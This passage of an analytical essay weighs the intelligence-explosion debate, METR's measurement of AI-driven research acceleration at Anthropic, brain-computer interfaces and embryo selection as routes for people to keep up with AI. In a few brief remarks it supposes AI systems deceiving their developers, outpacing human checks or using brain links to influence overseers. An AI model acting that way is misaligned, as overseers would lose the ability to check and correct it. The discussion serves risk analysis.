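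Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, exponential growth in computing power improved performance only linearly. This argument depends on the scale used to measure performance, as the example of Elo ratings showed, and no chess scale measures the ability to do AI research. Thorstad reasonably replies that advocates of an explosion should then supply a better measure.

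He also concedes that falling research productivity may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". His argument is strongest against growth over many orders of magnitude. But people could lose control of AI well before it had grown that much, since a system would not need to be a thousand times as intelligent as its developers to deceive them or to work faster than they can check.

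### Chalmers's defence and the race between effort and difficulty

The philosopher David Chalmers defended the intelligence explosion hypothesis in 2010 with what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds, the gains do not shrink from one round of improvement to the next. As Thorstad quotes him, Chalmers even expected a 10 per cent increase in ability to be followed by an improvement of well over 10 per cent. His evidence was that Alan Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance, even though the difference between them is relatively small.

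Thorstad has two objections. The first is that the example comes from a single moment at the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that proportionality would hold over a long series of improvements. The second is that Chalmers treats intelligence and the ability to design machines as interchangeable. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still could not have done his work. Both objections seem right, and they leave the proportionality thesis without much evidence, though they do not show that it is false.

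Bostrom defines the speed of AI progress as the design effort applied to AI divided by the difficulty of improving it further. Thorstad argues that the difficulty will rise, but the loop also raises the effort, because better AI systems supply more research labour. The outcome depends on which rises faster, so falling productivity per researcher isn't enough to show that the loop will stop.

The chip industry shows how much the other half can matter. In Jones's equation for research, the percentage growth rate of A is δ·L^λ·A^(−β). For this rate to stay constant, L^λ has to grow exactly as fast as A^β, so

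(growth rate of A) / (growth rate of L) = λ/β

Once AI does the research, the loop speeds up if each doubling of research effort yields more than one doubling of output. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor counts doubled about 21.5 times. Research productivity fell eighteen-fold over that period, so the industry needed about eighteen times as much research effort, or a little over four doublings, to keep up the pace. Each doubling of effort therefore yielded about five doublings of transistor counts. If chips had been able to do chip research in proportion to their transistor counts, progress would have accelerated strongly, despite the fall in productivity that Thorstad cites.

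Chips could not do that, and chip research also needs laboratories and equipment that extra thinking cannot replace. The calculation shows only that getting less from each researcher does not rule out an explosion. Predicting a stall requires the same ratio for AI.

### Returns to software research

Eth and Davidson (2025) try to estimate that ratio in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They consider AI systems that can do every part of AI research, from choosing questions to testing the results, and assume that computing power stays fixed. This sets aside chip manufacturing, which is slow and where Thorstad's physical limits are strongest. Soon after such systems exist, they argue, a developer could run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Progress would speed up at once, but whether it then kept accelerating would depend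 on the returns to software research.

To estimate those returns, Eth and Davidson compared how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown, using the number of human researchers in the field as a stand-in for effort. They found that software has probably improved faster, which puts the ratio of the two growth rates above 1. In their model, the feedback would then overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and AI systems could become dramatically more capable within months on the same hardware.

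A weak point is how research effort is measured. AI researchers also need computing power for experiments, and developers have expanded that too. Suppose, for illustration, that software efficiency doubles every year, the number of researchers every two years, and computing power for experiments every six months. If only researchers matter, the ratio is 2 and the loop accelerates. If researchers and computing power contribute equally, total effort has been doubling 1.25 times a year. Once computing power is fixed, AI can raise only the researchers' half, so the same history of progress implies a ratio of 0.5/1.25 = 0.4, and the loop stalls.

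Eth and Davidson recognise that fixed computing power limits the number of experiments and that training a new system can take months. They think plausible workarounds exist, since better algorithms have repeatedly reduced the computing power needed for both experiments and training runs. Their answer is reasonable, but it requires efficiency gains to carry over to the experiments that matter most, which may be the largest ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, takes up the same issue. It discusses a model of how AI may speed up AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough for the acceleration to sustain itself.

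### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Historical ratios come mostly from a time when people did nearly all AI research, but in 2026 it became possible to look for the loop more directly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

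METR measured capability with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard tests into one score. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate varies considerably depending on the method, as the table shows.

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace |
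|---|---|
| Index scores of Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | about 2 |

METR was less certain of its overall judgement than of its main index estimate. Most of the METR staff on the project settled on about 2, though some disagreement remained. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3, according to its summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German. This is an informal range, not a second confidence interval.

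The figure of 1.4 is a serious qualification. METR offers two possible explanations for it, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less closely tuned to standard tests than its competitors' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the estimate of 1.7 that Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model because METR included newer, unreleased models. Outsiders therefore cannot check some of the most important data points.

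A faster pace would not by itself be evidence of a loop, since a company can also speed up by spending more on training. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, with substantial uncertainty, and that other causes mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI would have added about 0.8 and everything else about 0.2. At the bottom of the range, where the pace is 1.1, AI would have added only about 0.08.

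Anthropic's employees reported far larger effects. In informal polls, they estimated that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive, twice their estimate for an earlier model a few months before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and faster individuals do not make a whole company equally fast. The bottleneck formula shows how both figures could be roughly right. If AI sped up half of the work twelvefold and left the other half unchanged, the work as a whole would go 1.8 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast assistant would only double the overall speed, and further acceleration would require AI to take over part of the remaining half.

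Counts of code raise a similar problem. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but cautioned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that standard economic models still imply that coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic can achieve. His argument assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree.

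METR writes in its summary that a marked acceleration would have been surprising beforehand because of diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power. After seeing the data, it found no evidence that algorithms, training compute, computing power for experiments or a lack of data would block further progress in the next twelve months. But it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of particular bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

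Readers can do little to test it. METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Much of the removed evidence was also open to several interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the exact causes would help others go faster. His argument is plausible, but it awkwardly implies that the case for withholding evidence about what drives the loop grows stronger as that evidence improves.

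### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed with this conclusion for the models of that time, but found the evidence inadequate. The report relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. Any forecast of a stall that is based only on full automation has the same weakness.

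In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The central estimate there was just below two, and Anthropic considered a factor above two plausible, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

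Shortly before METR published, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it already has. McCandlish said on 5 November that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed, including where it stands against its safety policy. That analysis would not be independent, but it could show whether people with all the data reach a similar figure.

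### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, accepts that METR's finding is real but disputes its interpretation. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he distinguishes two kinds of recursion. In weak recursion, which is common in the history of technology, a technology is an important input for making more and better versions of itself, as when railways carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, which has never happened as far as anyone knows, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own. Ball sees ample evidence of weak recursion at AI companies but almost none of strong recursion, since people probably still specify most of the tasks.

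METR's findings largely support him on this. Employees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and according to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role.

Ball also points out that although METR ruled out faster growth of training compute, Anthropic needs computing power to run the AI systems that write code, design experiments and analyse results. Every leading developer has expanded this enormously since METR's baseline period. The growth equation represents this computing power as C, which the simplest version of the model holds constant. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.6, so that the growth exponent is 0.9 and the loop would lose speed if C stayed constant. If a company quadruples C, progress still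 becomes twice as fast, because 4^0.5 is 2. Observers would correctly say that AI caused the acceleration, but it would have come from the company's spending on computing power, and the percentage growth rate would start to fall again once C stopped growing.

This is perhaps the best current argument for a stall, because no company can quadruple its spending indefinitely. But more capable AI may generate the revenue to buy more computing power, which would weaken the argument by adding an economic loop to the technical one.

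Even weak recursion could be fast. Hyperdimensional accepts that it could make capabilities rise faster over the coming year than ever before, with greater dangers in fields such as chemical design. Ball opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, but he supports outside evaluators and audits at the largest companies even if recursion stays weak.

### What the measurements can settle

METR's evidence makes it hard to argue that diminishing returns have already cancelled out the benefits of using AI in AI research, at least at Anthropic and on tasks with clear answers. It is much less informative about what comes next, because the main estimate only compares the average pace before and after October 2025. The result would be the same whether a single improvement in tools or methods doubled the pace, which will now stay at its new level, or the pace is still rising because each new model speeds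 up work on the next. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have recently increased further, which would fit the second explanation, but the public evidence is not enough to tell which is right.

A new type of model can speed up AI progress without any feedback from AI to AI research. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the original index, fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The apparent cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

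Better data over the next few years could narrow this down, especially data on how the pace of progress changes when a company's computing power for research stays roughly constant. If progress kept speeding up, the growth exponent would probably be above 1 for the moment. If it slowed whenever spending levelled off, Ball's account would seem more plausible. Developers hold these figures but have commercial reasons to keep them secret.

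Even perfect data of this kind could not show whether growth will become singular, for the reason Ord gave. Thorstad's objection to local evidence also applies to forecasts of a stall. A slow year would not show that the loop had stopped for good, because a new method might restart it.

Leaving the loop alone is justified only if returns fall enough to stall it before AI systems become too capable or too fast for people to control, and none of these studies estimates where that point lies. Thorstad replies that precautions also have costs, noting that concern about an explosion has already moved charitable money away from global health and development. This is a good reason to prefer cheap responses or ones with other benefits, but it does not help estimate when people would lose control.

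## Connecting human brains to machines

If the loop does not stall on its own, people might keep control of it by becoming more capable along with the machines. One proposal is to connect human minds to computers, so that every improvement in AI also improves the people who use it.

People could leave their brains as they are and use better software. They could also use a brain-computer interface, a device that turns brain activity into commands, to communicate with a computer faster than hands and voice allow, or connect hardware that does part of their thinking, like an extra region of the brain. Software tools already speed up research, as METR found at Anthropic, and interfaces have helped paralysed people regain some of their ability to communicate. Hardware that extends a person's thinking remains speculative.

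### From amplification to merger

Vinge called the idea "intelligence amplification". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* he judged it very likely to be a much easier way to reach superhuman ability than AI alone, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. Engineers could build on a working mind without fully understanding it first. He thought that even in 1993 a person with a PhD and a good computer could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test.

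Most of his suggestions concerned software. He wanted programs that let human intuition guide a numerical search, chess tournaments open to teams of people and computers, and decision-support systems that take guidance from the user as well as give it. He also hoped that networks would let a group of people work as a "combination organism", and he expected the internet to advance faster than anything else on his list.

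Vinge's ideas for direct links to the brain were more cautious. Because people learn flexibly, he thought a slow link might work even if its electrodes did not reach exactly the right neurons, and that even 100 bits per second would help stroke patients. A link to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but it would need an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes. Adding a fast channel to those the brain already has would be far harder, so he suggested animal experiments in which the connection is present while the embryo's brain is forming.

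In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil forecast that people would gradually merge with machines as implants took over a growing share of their thinking, and he dated the singularity to 2045. He expected microscopic robots to scan the brain from inside during the 2020s. The neuroscientist David Linden objected that the brain has too little free space for such robots to move, and that understanding of the brain grows much more slowly than data about it.

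The entrepreneur Elon Musk gave a similar purpose for Neuralink, the implant company he co-founded. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, quote him as saying that a fast interface would let people be "symbiotic with AI". He thinks people have a "bandwidth problem", meaning that their fingers transmit too little information per second. His argument holds only if communication is what limits people, and if a person connected to a much faster AI system would still have something to contribute.

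### How an implant reads intentions

Many people who cannot move or speak still produce the brain signals that would normally control their muscles. Surgeons place electrodes in or on the motor cortex, the part of the brain that sends these signals, to record the electrical activity of nearby neurons. To calibrate the system, the participant tries to make movements or say sentences chosen by the researchers. A machine-learning program learns which patterns of activity accompany each attempt, and can then estimate from new activity what the participant is trying to do.

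The program moves a cursor by translating attempted hand movements into movements on the screen. Typing can use the same signals. Neuroscience News' *Investigational Brain Implant Restores High-Speed Communication* describes a system in which each letter corresponds to one finger moving up, moving down or curling. For speech, the program first estimates phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, and then assembles them into words. According to Τα Νέα's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026), Neuralink calibrated one participant's speech system by having him speak aloud, then mouth the words, and finally only imagine saying them.

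### The best results so far

Speed and accuracy have not improved together. In 2023 a woman with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys muscle control, reached 62 words per minute with a speech implant. Brown University (2023) reported that this was more than three times the previous record, though English speakers converse at about 160 words per minute. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the system got almost a quarter of the words wrong. According to Impact Lab's *Breakthrough in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), a team at the University of California, Davis, achieved 97.5 per cent accuracy a year later with 256 electrodes in a man with ALS, but at about 32 words per minute.

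The same man, Casey Harrell, then used his implant at home for almost two years. The US National Institutes of Health's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) reports more than 3,800 hours of use for conversations, video calls and messages. His caregivers learned to set up the system without the researchers. Being able to use the implant at home is probably more important for patients than a speed record, because earlier successes came mostly from supervised laboratory sessions.

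In another 2026 result, two paralysed people typed by attempting finger movements. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that the faster participant reached 22 words per minute. Neuralink claims up to 40 words per minute for typing by imagining finger movements, according to *Neuralink* (2026), a compilation of the company's announcements by the enthusiast site Tesla Mag.

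| Result | Participants | Best speed (words per minute) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, 2023 | 1 | 62 | 23.8% of words wrong |
| Speech, 2024 | 1 | about 32 | 2.5% of words wrong |
| Speech at home, 2026 | 1 | not given | user rated 79% of 180,000 sentences correct or mostly correct |
| Typing, 2026 | 2 | 22 | 1.6% of words wrong |
| Neuralink typing, January 2026 | not given | 40 | not given |

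Neuralink had 21 participants and trials in four countries in late January 2026. No health authority has approved its implant for general use. In its first patient, some of the threads carrying the electrodes pulled back from the brain tissue. The company says that changes it then made improved the signal in 18 of the next 20 participants, and that the device has caused no serious adverse events. FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256* lists an October 2028 completion date for the company's speech trial, with results due a year later.

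One participant in the speech trial has used his implant to telephone his wife in a synthetic voice and to give instructions to Grok, an AI agent that carries out tasks on his computer. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) adds that Neuralink has tested these prototypes with only one person and has not published their speed, accuracy or reliability. The prototypes come closer to Musk's symbiosis than earlier trials did and could greatly help someone who cannot speak, but the link to Grok only lets the user give instructions that other people can already give by dictation.

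Merge Labs, a newer company, wants to avoid implants in brain tissue. TechInformed quotes the company's plans to connect with neurons "using molecules instead of electrodes" and to reach deep into the brain with ultrasound. *Merge Labs* (Chowdhry, 2026) reports that the company raised $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital and other investors. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* presents brain-computer interfaces as a natural way for anyone to interact with AI. These sources describe what the company hopes to build and give no measured performance to compare with the results in the table.

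Some brain-computer interfaces already work without surgery. *High-Density EEG Enables the Fastest Visual Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025) describes a system that records brain activity through the scalp and infers which of up to 200 targets a person is looking at. Fifteen people averaged about 485 bits per minute, or 8 bits per second, in its best configuration. Users still have to move their eyes from target to target, so the body still limits their speed. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* found a much lower rate for the Brainfingers interface, less than 0.5 bits per second, against roughly 5 to 6 for an ordinary mouse.

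### Whether bandwidth is the bottleneck

Musk's argument works only if the brain has much more to communicate than the body can pass on. Zheng and Meister dispute this. They estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A fast typist produces 120 words per minute, or about ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

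Slow fingers could explain that result, so they also looked at tasks that separate perception from movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it blindfolded. Identifying one arrangement out of all the possible ones takes 65 bits, and a champion studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 12 bits per second before the first turn. Competitors also tend to spend about as long studying the cube as turning it, whereas the turning should take much longer if their hands were the bottleneck.

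The figure of 10 bits per second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister collected rates ranging from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 39 for speech and as many as 50 for recognising objects. Even the highest is tiny compared with the billion bits per second that the senses take in. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate through his implant at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead.

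An interface's score in bits per second depends on how the bits are counted. The best typist in the 2026 trial produced 110 characters per minute, which is 1.8 bits per second at one bit per character. If every letter of the alphabet were equally likely, each would carry 4.7 bits and the rate would be 8.6 bits per second. Neuralink puts an able-bodied person with a mouse at 8 to 10 bits per second and says that several of its participants have reached this range. Cursor tests typically count choices among equally likely targets, so a participant can score in this range and still type much more slowly than a healthy person.

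Critics have mostly objected to what the 10-bit figure leaves out. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate". But he found the argument nearly airtight for conscious tasks. Since supervising AI is a conscious task, his objection does little to support Musk's case.

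Matt Angle, who heads the interface company Paradromics, has a commercial interest in fast implants but accepts that people decide slowly. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* he argues that a device must still record in high resolution to find the few bits that matter, just as a traffic camera needs a sharp image to read a short number plate. He also defends fast interfaces for the experiences they could restore, since a blind person who wants to see a child's face gains little from a spoken description. These are good reasons to build better implants for patients, but not to expect that the implants would make anyone think faster.

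A more open question is whether the brain holds a faster stream of ideas that existing tests miss. Jiang's *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) notes that the estimates cannot rule this out, because they all come from people using their natural bodies. But Jiang doubts that adding electrodes would speed up human expression proportionally. More electrodes reveal more brain activity, including words that a person is only considering, reading silently or holding back. The person must still choose what to express, and attention and working memory limit how fast anyone can choose.

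Suppose the optimists are partly right and an implant raises a typist's output from 10 to 50 bits per second. If entering instructions takes up a fifth of a researcher's time, even an instantaneous interface would speed up the researcher's work by only 25 per cent. The gain would also come only once, while the loop keeps repeating. In the earlier example where computing speed doubles every three months, AI would match that fivefold improvement in about seven months.

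Adding thinking capacity would escape this limit, because the extra thinking would take place in the hardware. It would also require sending information into the brain in a usable form, and the technology for this is much less advanced than for reading signals out. Zheng and Meister wrote in 2024 that after decades of work on retinal implants, every patient was still legally blind, and that the major companies had gone out of business, leaving unsupported devices in people's eyes. Jiang argues that physical skills in particular cannot be copied like files. One pianist's brain activity would be of little use to another with different hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes. He leaves open whether purely factual knowledge, which would matter more for keeping up with AI research, might be easier to transfer.

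### What a person adds to a fast machine

The other assumption, that a person still contributes, holds for only some tasks. Vinge's chess teams existed for a time, and a good player could improve on a program's choices. Today's programs are so strong that a human partner has little to add. Zheng and Meister mention that in the computer game StarCraft, AI players may compete against people only if they limit themselves to a human rate of actions.

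People contribute more when a machine does not know what they want or cannot tell whether its work is good. Setting a goal takes few bits because, as Jiang points out, a short sentence can convey a great deal when speaker and listener share enough background. One sentence can start hours of work by an AI agent, and the person then spends their time checking the result. If an AI system produces in one hour something that takes a person five hours to check, it must either wait four hours out of every five or let four fifths of its work go unchecked. A faster channel from brain to computer would help only if it made the person understand the work faster, which none of the trials measured.

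A closer connection to the machine could even make the person's contribution harder to see. Interfaces gain speed partly by predicting the next word, which leaves the user fewer choices. If software supplied nine words in ten and the user seldom corrected it, output per minute could rise tenfold without the person deciding anything more than before. The pair might seem to an observer like one very capable mind, although the software would make most of the decisions. Angle sees a related drawback in robotic limbs that an AI copilot mostly controls, because their users become passengers in their own actions.

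A person who adds nothing to performance may still be worth keeping in the process for safety, since a well-timed refusal requires communicating only one bit of information. This works only if the person has enough time and understanding to refuse for good reasons. It also requires developers to accept the delay, and a brain implant does not change the incentive to gain speed over competitors by removing the person.

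### Amplified people could speed up the loop

Even if the technical obstacles disappeared, amplification might speed up the process it is supposed to help people survive. AI researchers would be among the obvious customers for anything that made them more productive. In Jones's equation, doubling each researcher's productivity doubles the speed of AI development.

The effect is stronger if better AI also makes the amplification better. Suppose that a fixed number of people do all the research and that their productivity rises in proportion to A^s, where A is AI capability as before and s measures how much they benefit from it. The equation becomes

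dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β+s)

The growth exponent then exceeds 1 whenever s is greater than β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of AI capability would have to make researchers more than 41 per cent more productive for the exponent to exceed 1. An explosion could therefore begin without any automated researchers, and a rule that kept people in every research job would not prevent it.

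Software tools already create this kind of feedback, which Ball calls weak recursion. Implants would add to it only if they made people much better at research, which seems unlikely in the next few years. OpenAI nevertheless expects AI to accelerate Merge's research and development. If the resulting interfaces helped people build AI, the two technologies would speed each other up.

Amplification could still improve safety if it helped the people who oversee AI more than the people who develop it. Inspectors might receive the best tools first, or companies might use them mainly to find faults in AI systems. But a general-purpose interface does not favour either group, so the safety benefit would depend on who gets it and what they use it for. A link that can write to the brain would also give an AI system a new way to influence its overseers, far more direct than the helpful advice that worried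 Vinge.

Vinge had hoped that amplification would prove clearly safer than AI. After reviewing his proposals in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he was sure only that people should consider them and that they might provide more options. Amplified individuals could form a "sinister elite", and humans carry an evolutionary history of deadly competition that a newly designed mind might lack. He also doubted that a person whose mind kept growing would still feel much kinship with their earlier self. If he was right, merging with machines might not keep ordinary people in control of the future, even if humanity's descendants inherited it.

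## Raising human intelligence through genetics

Genetic methods are meant to improve the quality of people's thinking, which an implant would leave much as it was, even though it might let them communicate with machines faster. Parents would choose or alter their embryos' genes so that their children grow up more intelligent, and some of those children might later work out how to make AI safe. Clinics already sell a weak version of this, but methods strong enough to matter for AI do not yet exist, and any child they produced would need about twenty years to grow up.

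### Smarter people as a use for a halt

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) treated intelligence mainly as a source of economic and scientific progress. They expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the following fifty years. They added that eggs and sperm grown from stem cells could make the effects very large. In *New Paper* (2013), which announced a preprint of the article, MIRI suggested that, apart from simulating whole brains on computers, this might be the only kind of human augmentation powerful enough to change the odds that safe AI arrives before unsafe AI.

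Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes online as tsvibt, goes further in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. He believes safe AI depends on answers to philosophical problems that people alive today cannot solve in the few decades available. He wants to create many people with cognitive ability seven standard deviations above the mean, an IQ of 205 on the usual scale. By his count, natural variation produces one such person in a trillion, and fewer than a trillion people have ever lived.

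Eliezer Yudkowsky has long held a similar view. According to Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Yudkowsky considers augmentation a main way to avoid extinction, perhaps the main one, provided that someone first delays AGI for a while. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky writes that he and Nate Soares, with whom he wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created superhuman minds, but that rushing would destroy the benefits. Augmentation fits this position because a halt alone leaves the safety problem unsolved, and someone would still have to work on it during the halt.

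### How a clinic ranks embryos

Intelligence depends partly on thousands of genetic variants, almost all with tiny effects. To find them, researchers compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test results. They then calculate a person's polygenic score by adding up the variants that person carries, each weighted by how strongly it is associated with intelligence.

Embryo selection uses these scores during in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Doctors extract eggs, fertilise them and let the embryos grow for a few days. A laboratory then reads the DNA in a small sample of cells from each embryo and calculates the embryo's score. The doctors implant the embryo with the highest score. Because all the embryos have the same parents, selection can only use differences between siblings.

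The average benefit, compared with implanting an embryo at random, is

gain = E(n) × r × σ

Here E(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, r is the correlation between the score and the trait among siblings, and σ is the standard deviation of the trait among siblings. The correlation r is the square root of the share of variance that the score explains. If the IQs of siblings correlate at 0.5, σ is 15 × √(1 − 0.5), or 10.6 points.

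Suppose a couple has ten embryos and the score explains a tenth of the variance among siblings. E(10) is 1.54 and r is √0.1, or 0.316, so the gain is 1.54 × 0.316 × 10.6, about 5 IQ points. The table gives the gain for other cases.

| Embryos | Score explains 5% | Score explains 10% | Score explains 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 points | 1.9 points | 2.7 points |
| 5 | 2.8 points | 3.9 points | 5.5 points |
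| 10 | 3.6 points | 5.2 points | 7.3 points |
| 100 | 5.9 points | 8.4 points | 11.9 points |

Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain. Going from ten embryos to a hundred raises it by only 63 per cent, whereas a polygenic score that explains four times as much variance doubles it. A typical IVF cycle yields only about five usable embryos, and some of those fail to implant or miscarry. The pseudonymous writer Gwern modelled these losses in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, using data from two groups of IVF patients. The scores available in 2016 implied a gain of about 3 IQ points from ten embryos, but with the losses included, the gains for the two groups were 0.39 and 0.68 points. Scores have improved since then, but these losses still reduce the gain.

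### Predictions and tests

Shulman and Bostrom's figure was much higher. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their paper, reports an average gain of 11.5 points from choosing the best of ten embryos, based on a standard deviation of 7.5 points. Since 1.54 × 7.5 is 11.5, the calculation sets r to 1, which assumes that the score captures every relevant genetic difference between the embryos. The figure is therefore an upper limit for a future technology and greatly overstates what clinics can achieve today.

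Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, tested embryo selection using a real polygenic score, which explained 4.3 per cent of the variance in IQ. They randomly paired the genomes of 919 young Greek men who had taken cognitive tests and simulated ten embryos for each of 500 pairs. Selecting the best of ten embryos gained about 3 IQ points on average, and selecting the best of five gained about 2.5, close to what the formula gives.

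An average gain is a poor guide to the result for a particular child. Karavani and colleagues calculated that, even with a much better score, a selected child of average parents would have about a one in four chance of an IQ below 100. They could not check this on real children's IQs, so they used height, which scores predict better. In 28 large families whose children had already grown up, the child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven and was shorter than the family average in five.

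Two later sources with different attitudes to enhancement both estimate that, with better data, selecting among ten embryos could add about 6 IQ points. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical analysis, bases this figure on an ideal score that would explain about 14 per cent of the variance in IQ, compared with 4.9 per cent for a published score of the same type. *How to Make Superbabies*, which argues for stronger genetic methods, estimates that even two hundred embryos would yield only 11.5 points.

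Companies claim somewhat larger gains. USC Dornsife's *Embryo selection aimed at ensuring health, intelligence of children scrutinized* mentions a company that lets parents select embryos on predicted education, household income and cognitive ability. The developers of a newer commercial score report a correlation of about 0.45 with general ability within families. By the formula, that correlation implies a gain of about 7 IQ points from choosing among ten embryos and 5.5 from choosing among five.

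The correlation of 0.45 means that the score explains about 20 per cent of the variance, more than the critic's limit of 14 per cent. The two figures need not conflict, because the developers corrected for the inaccuracy of short intelligence tests. If 30 per cent of the variation in test results were noise, a score that explained 14 per cent of the variation in those results would explain 20 per cent of the variation in underlying ability. But then the company would already have nearly reached the best possible result, which would be surprising. The company keeps exactly how it builds its score secret, although its developers say that a comparison score built from public data supports the same conclusions.

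Testing within families matters because some early scores worked partly by identifying people from well-off groups or families, as *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains. Siblings share their ancestry and parents, so this information doesn't help in choosing between them. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, by some of the researchers behind the 2019 test, gives the same reason for expecting smaller gains in practice.

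The decisive test of embryo selection would compare the abilities of selected and unselected children once they reach adulthood. According to Gwern, the first baby selected using genetic scores for several traits was born in mid-2020, so that test is well over a decade away. *Foretelling the Future*, a review of embryo testing, still calls polygenic screening experimental and says that most of the data come from models.

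If the gain really is 5 points, an IQ above 145 would be about 2.8 times as common among selected children. If a tenth of all births came from selected embryos, which Gwern considers about the most that IVF could ever reach in the US, the total number of such people would rise by about 18 per cent. A country might welcome that increase, but it would fall far short of producing the new kind of researcher that Benson-Tilsen has in mind.

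### Repeated selection and editing

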